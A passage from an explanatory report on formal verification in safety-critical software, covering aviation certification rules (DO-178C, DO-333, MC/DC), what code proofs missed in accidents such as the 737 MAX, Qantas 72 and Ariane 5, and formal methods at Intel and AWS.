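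Proving the corrected version took about 48 hours on a Pentium 4 with 256 megabytes of memory. The first attempts never finished, and the engineers had to prove some intermediate facts to help the tool. A modern computer would be much faster, but several difficulties had little to do with computing power.

One problem was how to define "flying". The spoiler function already calculated whether the aircraft was on the ground. If the engineers had used the same calculation in the safety requirement, the design would have met it automatically, even if the calculation was wrong. They had to find a definition that didn't depend on it. A flight simulator avoids this problem because it tracks the simulated aircraft's position.

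The model also contained no flight dynamics, so the tool could return counterexamples that no real aircraft could produce. The counterexamples were 50 to 160 cycles long, and an expert had to work out whether each one could happen in flight. The tool kept returning the same counterexample until the engineers changed the property to exclude it.

To keep the analysis manageable, the engineers also left out sensor faults and computer resets and assumed that all the wheels turned at the same speed. The result for the corrected spoiler design holds only under these assumptions. Bochot and colleagues concluded that model checking was worthwhile for a few critical functions and a limited set of their behaviours, but was not ready to be used as widely as Airbus already used formal methods on code.

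## What do the certification rules require, and what may a proof replace?

Airbus could stop unit-testing a function only because the certification authorities accepted a proof instead. An authority such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in Europe approves the aircraft as a whole, and the manufacturer, called the applicant, has to supply the evidence for its software. Applicants normally follow DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) calls this "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. An applicant may propose an alternative, but EASA then has to agree, for that product, that it is equally safe.

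### From requirements to object code

DO-178C sets objectives rather than prescribing a way of developing software, and the applicant plans activities to meet them. Engineers derive high-level requirements from the requirements for the aircraft system. They then write low-level requirements and a software architecture, then source code, and finally produce the executable object code, the machine instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. At each stage somebody must check that the result complies with the previous stage and trace it in both directions, so that every requirement is implemented in the code and no code lacks a requirement.

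Reviews and analyses are enough to verify the requirements and the source code, but for the object code the standard relies mainly on tests. Each test comes from a requirement, and the tests must include both normal and abnormal inputs.

The number of objectives grows with the software level. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 28 objectives for level D under the older DO-178B, 57 for C, 65 for B and 66 for A. DO-178C slightly raised the number for level A and lowered it for level D. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that level D applicants no longer have to submit low-level requirements or source code. This makes it easier for them to use software whose vendor keeps the source secret.

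### Four tests out of eight

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

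Suppose a low-level requirement says that the ground spoilers extend if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground:

A and (B or C)

The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
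| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions may need only 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

Level B would require only one true outcome and one false one, which tests 1 and 2 provide. If a programmer forgot the right wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both of those tests but fail test 4.

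MC/DC can still miss errors. Suppose the programmer wrote the condition so that the spoilers extend only if exactly one set of wheels is on the ground. This version passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it, but the spoilers stay in when both sets of wheels have touched down. MC/DC doesn't require a test of that case, though a sensible tester would include one. A proof has to cover all eight combinations, so it would fail for this version.

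Rushby points out that MC/DC checks the requirements and the code as well as the thoroughness of the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. To reach every branch, they need requirements about as detailed as the code. If some code remains unexecuted, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that nobody asked for. A method that replaces the tests therefore also has to ensure that the requirements are detailed enough and reveal any code they don't call for.

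### Winning credit under DO-178B

DO-178B, issued in 1992, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative method. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, notes that the applicant alone had to convince the authority that such a method deserved certification credit. The applicant had to show that the method satisfied the intent of each objective it replaced. But as Rushby observes, DO-178B did not state the intent of most objectives.

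The difficulty with unit proof was coverage. A proof covers every execution, but only for the properties engineers chose to prove, so Airbus had to show that these properties described everything the code could do. Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus demonstrated this completeness to the authorities by combining formal proof with reviews.

The argument succeeded, and Airbus received credit for unit proof on the A380. Joyce, who worked on the later rules, says persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial. Hayhurst writes in *Mending the Gap* that the avionics industry at large was hesitant to adopt formal methods, and that few developers had used them for credit.

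Companies normally negotiate aircraft certification with the authority. Wiels, in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, describes talks that continue throughout development. For each aircraft, the two sides start from the existing standards and settle special points in documents called Certification Review Items. A large manufacturer that will use a method on several aircraft has much more to gain from being the first to argue for a new kind of evidence than a small supplier with one product.

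### What DO-333 changed

The standard's publishers, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, began revising DO-178B in 2005. One complaint they had received was that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a project that used formal methods. The person who made it wanted to know how to handle formal methods when a project used them, but did not want the standard to recommend them. A subgroup with members from Airbus, Dassault-Aviation, Rockwell Collins, the FAA and EASA wrote the formal-methods supplement, DO-333, which was published with DO-178C in December 2011.

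Since DO-333, applicants have been able to claim certification credit for proof without first arguing that proof can count. They must still show that the notation is precise, the analysis is sound, every assumption is justified, and someone has reviewed each formal requirement against the original wording. Applicants who use formal methods only to look for bugs, and still do all the usual verification, can ignore DO-333.

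A formal model may leave out details only if everything engineers prove about the model is also true of the real system. DO-333 calls such a model a conservative representation. Joyce illustrates this with a power supply that has three inputs, x, y and z. In essence, x and y can both switch the power on, and z switches it off. If an engineer deletes y from the model, they can prove that the power stays off after z until the next x. A technician who relied on this proof could get an electric shock when y arrives. A conservative model would instead allow the power to come on at any time after z. Engineers could prove less about that model, but whatever they proved would also be true of the real power supply.

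### Four replacements for structural coverage

A proof does not execute the code, so structural coverage can't measure how thorough the proof is. DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four activities, and Moy and Ledinot explain how Airbus carries out each of them for unit proof.

Engineers must verify each requirement completely, along with the assumptions behind its proof. At Airbus, unit proof covers each low-level requirement, and engineers verify every assumption the proofs use.

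The set of requirements must also be complete. Suppose the spoiler contract specified only when the spoilers must extend. A function that always extended them, even in flight, would satisfy it. Under DO-333, applicants must therefore show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. Airbus's proof tool checks that each contract covers all possible inputs, as it did for the driver function with its busy and error bits. People then check that the contract gives the value of every output in every case. Brown and colleagues add that an applicant who cannot demonstrate completeness has to go back to structural coverage.

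Another activity is checking for unintended data flow. A function might return the right result but also overwrite a variable not mentioned in its contract. At Airbus, designers specify which data each function uses and produces. The tool extracts the actual data flow from the C code, and an engineer compares it with the specification.

The remaining activity is to find extraneous code, which is code that does not trace to any requirement. Once the other three activities are complete, any code that can run has only the effects the requirements specify, so only unreachable code remains to be found. DO-333 leaves this to review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that a tool precise enough to be useful would miss some unreachable code, and the standard does not accept unsound tools. At Airbus, an independent reviewer checks the source code for it. The search is worthwhile because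 code that seems unreachable may run in a situation that the requirements did not anticipate.

In 2011 Joyce still doubted that existing tools could practically detect unintended functions. He warned that without an accepted substitute for structural coverage, applicants might have to do almost as much testing as before. His subgroup also concluded that developers could practically establish coverage of a component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of the two. A developer who proves half of a component's requirements may therefore save very little effort.

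### Object code and the tests that remain

Unit proof covers only the C code, so DO-333 requires evidence that the proved properties still hold after compilation. Airbus analyses the object code the compiler generates, including the effects of the chosen compiler options.

Developers who rely on testing face a smaller version of this problem. Pothon explains that, for level A software, they must identify any object code that the compiler or linker added and that does not correspond directly to the source, then verify that it is correct.

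*Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) proposes another kind of evidence that the compiler has translated proved code correctly. It applies to SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with a proof tool, whose contracts can also run as checks inside the program. Engineers first run the integration tests with these checks switched on. If the compiler has mistranslated a proved function, a check will very probably fail. The engineers then repeat the tests with the checks off and compare the outputs, to confirm that compiling the checks did not affect the rest of the code.

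This evidence comes from tests, so a compiler error could go undetected if no test triggers it. Moy considered it unrealistic to demonstrate that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, is a rare exception.

Some tests remain compulsory however much an applicant proves, because the software has to run on the real computer. Accounts differ in emphasis on how far proof may replace the other tests. Brown and colleagues, writing while the supplement was still a draft, expected testing to remain the primary means of verifying object code. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* says formal analysis may satisfy every objective for object code except compatibility with the target computer. AdaCore has an interest in this broader reading because it sells SPARK. Airbus still runs integration tests, which is closer to what Brown and colleagues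 expected.

### Qualifying the proof tool

Engineers have to qualify any tool whose results they rely on without checking. A separate standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this and defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. TQL-1 applies to tools that could insert an error into level A software, such as a code generator whose output nobody checks. A proof tool cannot insert an error, but it might fail to detect one.

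Two tool qualification levels (TQLs) are relevant to proof tools. TQL-5 is enough if the applicant claims credit only for the check that the tool performs. If the applicant also uses the result to drop or reduce another activity, level A and B software requires TQL-4. The tool's developers must then describe everything it does, document its architecture, and verify it against its own requirements. If they cannot provide this evidence, the applicant can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit.

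A tool is qualified for one use on one project. A vendor can sell it as qualifiable, but each applicant has to qualify it again, though earlier successful qualifications help.

Under DO-178B, Airbus qualified Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer by running them on representative cases and checking the results. Airbus therefore used tests to justify tools that replaced other tests, but it can use a tool thousands of times once the tool is qualified. The qualification tests could still miss a rare error in the tool.

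NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a possible way to avoid qualifying a model checker. Between 2014 and 2016, engineers at Rockwell Collins and researchers at the University of Iowa carried out a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. They also investigated having a model checker produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. The applicant would then qualify the checking program, which has the easier task.

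### Who has used the new rules?

In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how an applicant might use DO-333. *Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) presents the resulting flight guidance studies and describes evidence from each family of formal methods that could satisfy DO-178C's verification objectives. NASA says the studies do not represent a complete certification effort, so they do not show whether an authority would have accepted the evidence.

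In 2004, Dassault-Aviation began trying formal verification on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. It wanted to show that even abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions in the design, most of which limited a value to a range. The C code came from a graphical model, in units averaging about 50,000 lines. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handled the rest.

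Setting up the analysis took an expert about a person-month. The manual analysis it replaced took about as long, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. The trial is weaker evidence that proof can replace tests, because Dassault had never tested these assertions. It had considered such tests costly and inconclusive, and had relied on manual analysis instead.

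There seems to be no public count of projects that have claimed credit since 2011. Moy wrote in 2017 that no one had yet acknowledged using DO-333 in a certification project, and he blamed the lack of a general consensus on how to apply it. In 2020 the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, was still answering a question from industry about how DO-333's objectives apply to object code (*FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code*).

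Proof could still earn credit despite Moy's observation, because EASA allows applicants to keep using a DO-178B process with formal methods if it has accepted that process on an earlier certified project. They cannot, however, declare that the software satisfies DO-178C. Airbus could therefore continue to replace unit tests with proof without appearing as a user of DO-333. The authority's acceptance of Airbus's plans for three new products, reported in 2020, suggests that proof was still earning credit there.

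Some firms use formal tools without replacing the tests. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Collins Aerospace uses model checkers to automate reviews and generate tests for crew alerting and flight controls, which can save hundreds of person-days. Rolls-Royce also generates tests with a model checker. The authority then receives familiar evidence, and the applicant does not have to argue that a proof covers the code.

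Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. *You keep using that word* (2015) points out that most avionics developers are unfamiliar with formal methods, while most developers of formal tools are unfamiliar with certification.

The 2011 documents are still in force. Pothon and Ochem (2025) describe them as the current rules in *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, and LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* lists only additional guidance since then, for example on multi-core processors.

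### Commands, permissions and customers

European railway standards recommend formal proof more strongly than aviation standards do. EN 50128 and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, "highly recommend" it at SIL 3 and 4. A developer that omits a highly recommended technique must justify the alternative, but the standard itself accepts combinations of techniques that do not include proof. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recommends formal approaches according to how critical a component is.

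Neither industry's standard requires proof. Applicants that follow DO-178C for level A software must achieve MC/DC or justify a substitute. The railway standard recommends proof, but this has had a weaker effect. When RATP could no longer insist on B, some suppliers offered it software they had developed without any proof.

DO-333 permits proof but does not require it, so it is useful only to a firm that already has a reason to want proof. Airbus had a reason because it develops much of its critical software itself and pays for the tests. A supplier whose tests already satisfy the certification authority may see little reason to retrain its engineers and argue for a different kind of evidence.

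RATP's tender for Line 14 was more effective than either standard at getting suppliers to use formal methods, because Matra could not win the contract without them. However, a customer can impose such a requirement only on firms that want its business.

Regulators also have a reason not to require a particular method, since a standard tied to one could become outdated as tools change. The committee that revised DO-178B therefore wanted the standard's objectives to be independent of any technology.

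### Do the rules judge the process or the product?

Critics object that standards such as DO-178C judge how developers worked more than what they produced. Souyris and colleagues describe the reasoning behind DO-178B as process-based assurance, in which the authorities consider software fit to fly if its developer successfully performs all the prescribed activities. Product-based assurance would require evidence that the program itself has the properties it needs.

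Regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, but DO-178B's objectives concern correctness, not failure rates. Rushby points out that it isn't obvious why meeting 66 objectives instead of 57 should make failures rarer by any particular factor. One answer he discusses is that more evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs.

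The main defence of process-based rules is that testing cannot provide the product evidence that critics want. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, even a test on a thousand computers running in parallel would take more than a century to produce a single failure. Rushby also argues that the approach seems to have worked. He gives some of the credit to diligent oversight, thorough accident investigations and an industry that changes its designs slowly, all of which another industry could lack even if it copied the standard.

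An alternative is to let each applicant write a safety case, an explicit argument that its particular system is safe. This gives applicants more freedom to use new methods, but their arguments can be poor. Rushby cites a Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006. A review found that its safety case was worthless.

Proof provides evidence about the product, and DO-333 allows that evidence within a process-based standard. Souyris and colleagues suggest treating each proved part of a program as a small product with its own formal specification. But proving complete programs remained too costly, so the rest of a program still needed process-based assurance.

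## Did proof make trains and aircraft safer, and what did it leave uncovered?

Safety-critical software on trains and aircraft has an excellent safety record, but the record doesn't show how much proof contributed to it. In 2013, Moy and Ledinot reported that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements. That record comes almost entirely from software that had passed tests and reviews, not proofs. Few avionics developers had replaced any tests with proof by then.

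### What a clean record can show

If tested software has caused no deaths of this kind, proved software cannot do better. A useful comparison needs a measure that is not already zero, such as the number of coding defects found after delivery.

Moy and Ledinot's claim is also narrow, covering only deaths caused by code that departs from its requirements. It excludes crashes caused by code that correctly implements a dangerous requirement.

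Failure rates in service are hard to compare because failures are so rare. If a fleet's software fails at a true rate of r per hour, the chance of flying 30 million hours without a software failure is e^(−30,000,000 r). That chance drops to 5% when r is one per 10 million hours, so a clean record rules out only higher rates, with 95% confidence. The usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, a hundred times lower. A fleet with proved software and a fleet with tested software could both have clean records even if one was a hundred times safer than the other.

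Firms that choose proof also tend to do other things well, any of which could explain a good safety result. On Line 14, for example, RATP repeated the validation with its own methods, and the coded processor caught errors in execution.

A fair experiment would give two teams the same requirements and have one team prove its program and the other test it. An independent group would then count the coding defects left in each. Building a metro's software twice is expensive, so a cheaper option is to apply both methods to one program. RATP's work on SACEM and its PERF proofs came close to this, and showed that proof adds to what testing finds. It did not show that proof could replace testing, because proof was applied after testing and could find only the errors that remained.

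In 1997, Pfleeger and Hatton published *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods*, a rare comparison of defect rates. They studied an air-traffic information system for London whose developers had designed some parts formally and others informally. They found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code, although the finished system was very reliable and had also been thoroughly tested. The study covered formal specification and design, so it doesn't show how much proving the code would add.

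Individual failures can at least show which errors a proof of the code would miss. The official accounts of the six failures below do not report that anyone had formally proved the software involved, so none of them counts as a failure of proof.

### Dangerous requirements, correctly implemented

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reported too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first crash, found that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

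A proof of the MCAS code against its requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the software acted on one sensor's reading, as the requirements specified. A hazard analysis that gave enough weight to the risk of a false reading could have exposed the danger, as could simulator trials with pilots who did not know what was coming. Boeing's corrected version compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

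Comparing sensors is not always enough. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send occasional, wildly wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pitched the aircraft down, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

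The computers had a rule for bad angle-of-attack data. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the other two, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds later could arrive just as the computers returned to live data. Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and unit 1 sent 50. The average would be 26 degrees, and the computers would push the nose down to prevent a stall.

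The rule itself was at fault, so proving that the code followed it would not have helped. It might have helped to try to prove that the design never let wrong data from any one unit cause a nose-down command. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to achieve this, according to ATSB (2011). A model checker set up to allow any value from one unit at any moment could have returned the two spikes as a counterexample.

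But the result would have depended on how engineers modelled a faulty unit. If they had assumed that a unit sends at most one spike, the old rule would have passed. The ATSB found that the design and verification work had not fully considered frequent spikes. Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, about ten years before it began moving formal tools into its avionics teams. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations missed the flaw.

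The flaw was also within certification limits. It had affected one flight in more than 28 million hours, and the rules allow that rate for a failure whose effect is "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic".

### A new rocket and an old assumption

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry he chaired, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The program tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit that measured the rocket's orientation shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight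 data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The conversion had been safe on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. For example, a value that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5 if it grew in proportion.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning.

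A sound static analyser checks for this kind of error. Without a limit on the horizontal velocity, it would have warned about the conversion. Given Ariane 4's limit, it might have proved the conversion safe, and the proof would have been correct for Ariane 4. The tool could then have listed the limit among its assumptions, where a reviewer could compare it with Ariane 5's trajectory. In the real project, the assumption was buried in extensive documentation, and the inquiry found no direct justification for it in the source code.

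A realistic test would also have exposed the fault. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped that in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified.

The response to the error was a separate mistake. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. This is reasonable for a random hardware fault, because the backup will probably still work, but not for a software error that both units share. The failed calculation also had no purpose after lift-off. A proof that the error handler met its specification would not have exposed the mistake, because the specification itself required the handler to shut down a healthy computer in flight.

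### When the hardware changes a value

A program can also fail because a memory cell changes on its own. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, and there were 22 minor injuries, according to the American investigators' text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). French investigators report that the event lasted four to five seconds and provisionally place it during a switchover between two of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons (BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*).

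On 28 November, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. The problem affected about 6,000 jets, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Airlines had to replace software version L104 with the earlier L103+ before the jets could carry passengers again. In the worst case, an unwanted elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure, as the FAA explains in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

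The cause is still not certain. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress that day, which makes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* still described the computer's malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor".

A proof about source code cannot rule out a failure caused by a particle flipping a bit, because the proof assumes that an ordinary variable keeps its value until the program changes it. In a 16-bit number, a single flip can change the value by as much as 32,768.

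Returning to older software can still help, because software is one of the defences against bit flips. Daniels (2026) writes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that error-correcting memory repairs many flips but does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. The main defence is therefore to have several computers perform the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Daniels guesses that version L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little protection of its own.

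As a further defence, Daniels and his colleagues stored critical data in the A380's landing-gear software three times, once with every bit flipped. The number 5, for example, is 00000101 in eight bits, so its flipped copy is 11111010. If a particle changes one of the ordinary copies to 01000101, or 69, the program can flip the third copy back to 5, check that it matches the other ordinary copy, and restore the damaged one.

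Engineers could prove that a scheme like this works by letting any one copy change at any moment in their model and showing that the program still recovers the right value. This proof would not cover two copies changing at once, so hardware specialists would have to show that this is rare enough.

### One fault, two safeguards

On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, trains receive their speed limits by radio. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary limits that should have slowed them near level crossings. One approached a crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The control centre learned of the problem only because a driver reported it.

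Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch explains the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The computer that sent speed limits to trains had restarted the night before, which erased the temporary limits from its memory. A server should have sent them again, but one of its processes had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. Signallers were supposed to check the limits on a screen before letting trains run, but the failed process also updated that screen, which still showed the erased limits as active.

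The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had relied on the signallers' check because the server alone did not meet the required integrity level. Suppose the server fails to send the limits after one restart in 1,000, and the check independently misses one in 1,000 of those failures. One restart in a million would then be unsafe. If the fault that causes the server's failure also disables the check, one restart in 1,000 would be unsafe.

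Code-level proof could have exposed part of this. One written safety requirement was that the screen must always agree with the data received from the computer that controlled the trains. The program violated this requirement, and RAIB found that the relevant test did not check for it adequately. An attempt to prove that the program met the requirement would have failed, revealing the violation, provided that engineers had allowed for a corrupted database. But nobody had written a requirement for the screen's data path to be independent of the one that sent the limits. RAIB concluded that either a separate path or a monitor on the failed process would have prevented the incident.

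Memory that survives a restart would have prevented it too. Engineers added such memory on a French high-speed line that used the same server, mainly to avoid an inconvenient manual check after every restart. The safety case for the Welsh line drew on documents from the French project, but those documents predated the change.

The cause of the 2019 collision in Hong Kong was closer to an ordinary coding error. On 18 March, two trains without passengers collided at a crossover near Central station during a test of new metro signalling. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department blamed a programming error. When a third, standby computer took over from the main ones, it lacked the data needed to stop two trains from entering the crossover at the same time.

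A proof could have caught this error if the specification covered the changeover. The invariant is that two trains never have permission to use the crossover at the same time, whichever computer is in charge. B requires a proof that the initial state satisfies the invariant, and a takeover gives the standby computer a new initial state. Without the crossover data, that proof would have been impossible. A proof about one computer running without interruption would have missed the error. A simulator test of the changeover, with two trains heading for the crossover, could also have revealed it.

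### Can formal methods reach the requirements?

The main gap in code-level proof is that it doesn't catch errors in requirements. The 737 MAX had a dangerous requirement, Qantas flight 72 had an inadequate rule, and the specifications for Ariane 5 and the Cambrian line left out something essential. The six failures fit the pattern that Moy and Ledinot saw in fielded systems, where requirement errors outnumber coding errors, though well-known failures are not a representative sample.

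That pattern arises partly because verification has succeeded in removing coding errors. Suppose a product has ten coding errors and ten requirement errors, and better verification removes nine of the coding errors. The share of requirement errors rises from 50% to 91%, although the requirements are no worse. Requirements-based tests, like proof, miss requirement errors, because a tester who works from a wrong requirement will expect the wrong result.

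Defenders of formal methods reply that writing a formal specification exposes many of these errors before anyone proves anything. For example, a requirement that the Cambrian screen "always agrees with the data received" ignores the time data takes to arrive and appear. To write the requirement formally, an engineer would have to choose a maximum delay, perhaps five seconds, and state that everything on the screen is at most that old. The engineer would then have to decide what the screen should show if no update arrives in that time. A warning is an obvious choice, and it would have alerted the signallers.

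A formal specification for the 737 MAX might have used separate variables for the sensor's reading and the real angle. Any proof that MCAS acts only when the real angle is too high would then have needed the assumption that the two are close, which a reviewer could have questioned. But an engineer who used a single variable for both would never have seen the problem. Proof also cannot establish how quickly a startled pilot will react. Moy and Ledinot, who favour formal methods, accept that these methods cannot ensure that the software's requirements capture what makes the whole system safe.

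System-level proof, as on New York's Flushing Line, covers some of the remaining gaps. It can show that individually reasonable requirements do not together make a system safe. It still depends on assumptions about equipment and people, but specialists can examine those assumptions without reading the code. An engineer who knows air data units could have recognised that the assumption "a faulty unit sends at most one spike" was wrong.

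## Which conditions made formal methods succeed?

Line 14 and Airbus's flight-control software both run in fixed cycles, in surroundings that engineers could describe in advance. Both stay in service for decades, and outside partners spent years building the tools. These shared features may have caused the two successes, or they may just be common in railways and aviation. Successes in other industries help to show which. If a project succeeded without one of these features, that feature was not necessary, though it may still have made the work cheaper.

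### Intel and Amazon

Companies can sell ordinary processors and cloud services without approval from a safety authority. Intel still took up formal methods after 1994, when users discovered that its Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) write that verifying arithmetic circuits has been a focus at Intel ever since.

Intel replaced most tests of one large component of the Core i7, the execution cluster, with formal verification (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, 2009). The execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 kinds of elementary instruction. A single floating-point instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Before manufacture, a simulation of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles per second,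 while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. Simulating one second of the chip's operation would therefore take roughly 30 to 40 years.

Intel's engineers used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of particular values. For a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*, the simulator returns "a or b, but not both" for the sum and "a and b" for the carry. Engineers compare these formulas with the specification, so a single run covers all four possible inputs. This also works for 160 input bits, although engineers may have to split the problem when the formulas grow too large.

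The project took about 20 person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any one time, perhaps slightly more than a testing team would have needed. Three of the cluster's bugs reached the manufactured chip, fewer than from any other cluster. One escaped because a specification was incomplete, another because nobody had yet verified the relevant logic, and the third because the cluster correctly followed a faulty protocol. Kaivola and colleagues were judging their own work, but Intel kept using the method. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), comprehensive formal verification of execution engines had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

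Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used formal specification and model checking since 2011 (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). A later project fixed a problem in its storage service, S3, where a customer who saved a file and read it straight back could receive the old version. The fix required difficult changes to the protocol. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that the team modelled the new protocol and removed several design errors early in development.

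AWS also wanted faster software. A formal model helped engineers cut the network round trips needed to commit a distributed database transaction from 2 to 1.5. In another project, a proof showed that faster encryption code was still correct. The new code could improve throughput by up to 94% on one of Amazon's processors.

Some of the methods Brooker and Desai describe are forms of random testing, which do not cover every behaviour. For Cedar, AWS's language for access permissions, the team proved security properties of one implementation, then used that implementation to test the separate version meant for production. AWS's record is therefore evidence of success with designs and selected pieces of code, not with whole services.

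### An environment that engineers can describe

The proofs for Line 14 relied on stated properties of the track data. Airbus gave Astrée a range for each sensor and a maximum flight time. Without such limits, Astrée would have raised false alarms about situations that could never arise.

Intel's proofs covered every combination of bits, so the team did not have to limit the numbers its circuits might receive. But it did need assumptions about the signals arriving from the rest of the chip. A tool turned all these assumptions into checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and the team refined many of the assumptions based on the results.

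AWS's Firecracker program runs customers' virtual machines, and a malicious customer might try to break out of one. The Firecracker team proved key properties of the virtual machine's boundary that hold whatever the machine does. The machine can communicate with the emulated devices only through a defined protocol, so engineers could describe every message it might send without predicting which ones it would.

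Formal methods can therefore work in an environment that is hostile or has an astronomical number of possible inputs, as long as engineers can describe it. AWS has had more difficulty with overloads that sustain themselves. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. A brief fault makes every request time out, and customers' programs send each one three times. The service now receives 240 requests per second, so it stays overloaded after the fault ends. Brooker and Desai write that such failures do not fit neatly into the properties that engineers traditionally check. AWS increasingly uses simulation to study them.

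### Do the requirements have to be stable?

Software can be proved to meet a requirement only if the requirement is stated precisely. For run-time errors, the definition of C already provides that statement. In other cases engineers have to write it, which can be the hardest part. In the survey presented in *Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009), one respondent blamed a cost increase largely on the lack of precise, complete information about what the software should do.

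The work needed to change a formally verified program depends heavily on how much of the proof is automatic. If every change meant redoing a proof by hand, formal methods would suit only products that hardly ever change. Line 14 seems to be such a product, since its program needed no modification between 1998 and 2016.

Line 14's figures give a rough estimate of how much work automatic proof saves when software changes. People had to prove 2,254 of its 27,800 proof obligations interactively. Woodcock and colleagues put the effort for these at 7.1 person-months, or about 320 proofs per person-month. The 1994 tools proved 35% of obligations automatically. If a change affected a tenth of all the obligations, people using those tools would have to prove about 1,800, which would take nearly six person-months. At the final rate of 92%, they would have to prove about 220, which would take three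 weeks. This assumes the affected obligations are no harder than the rest.

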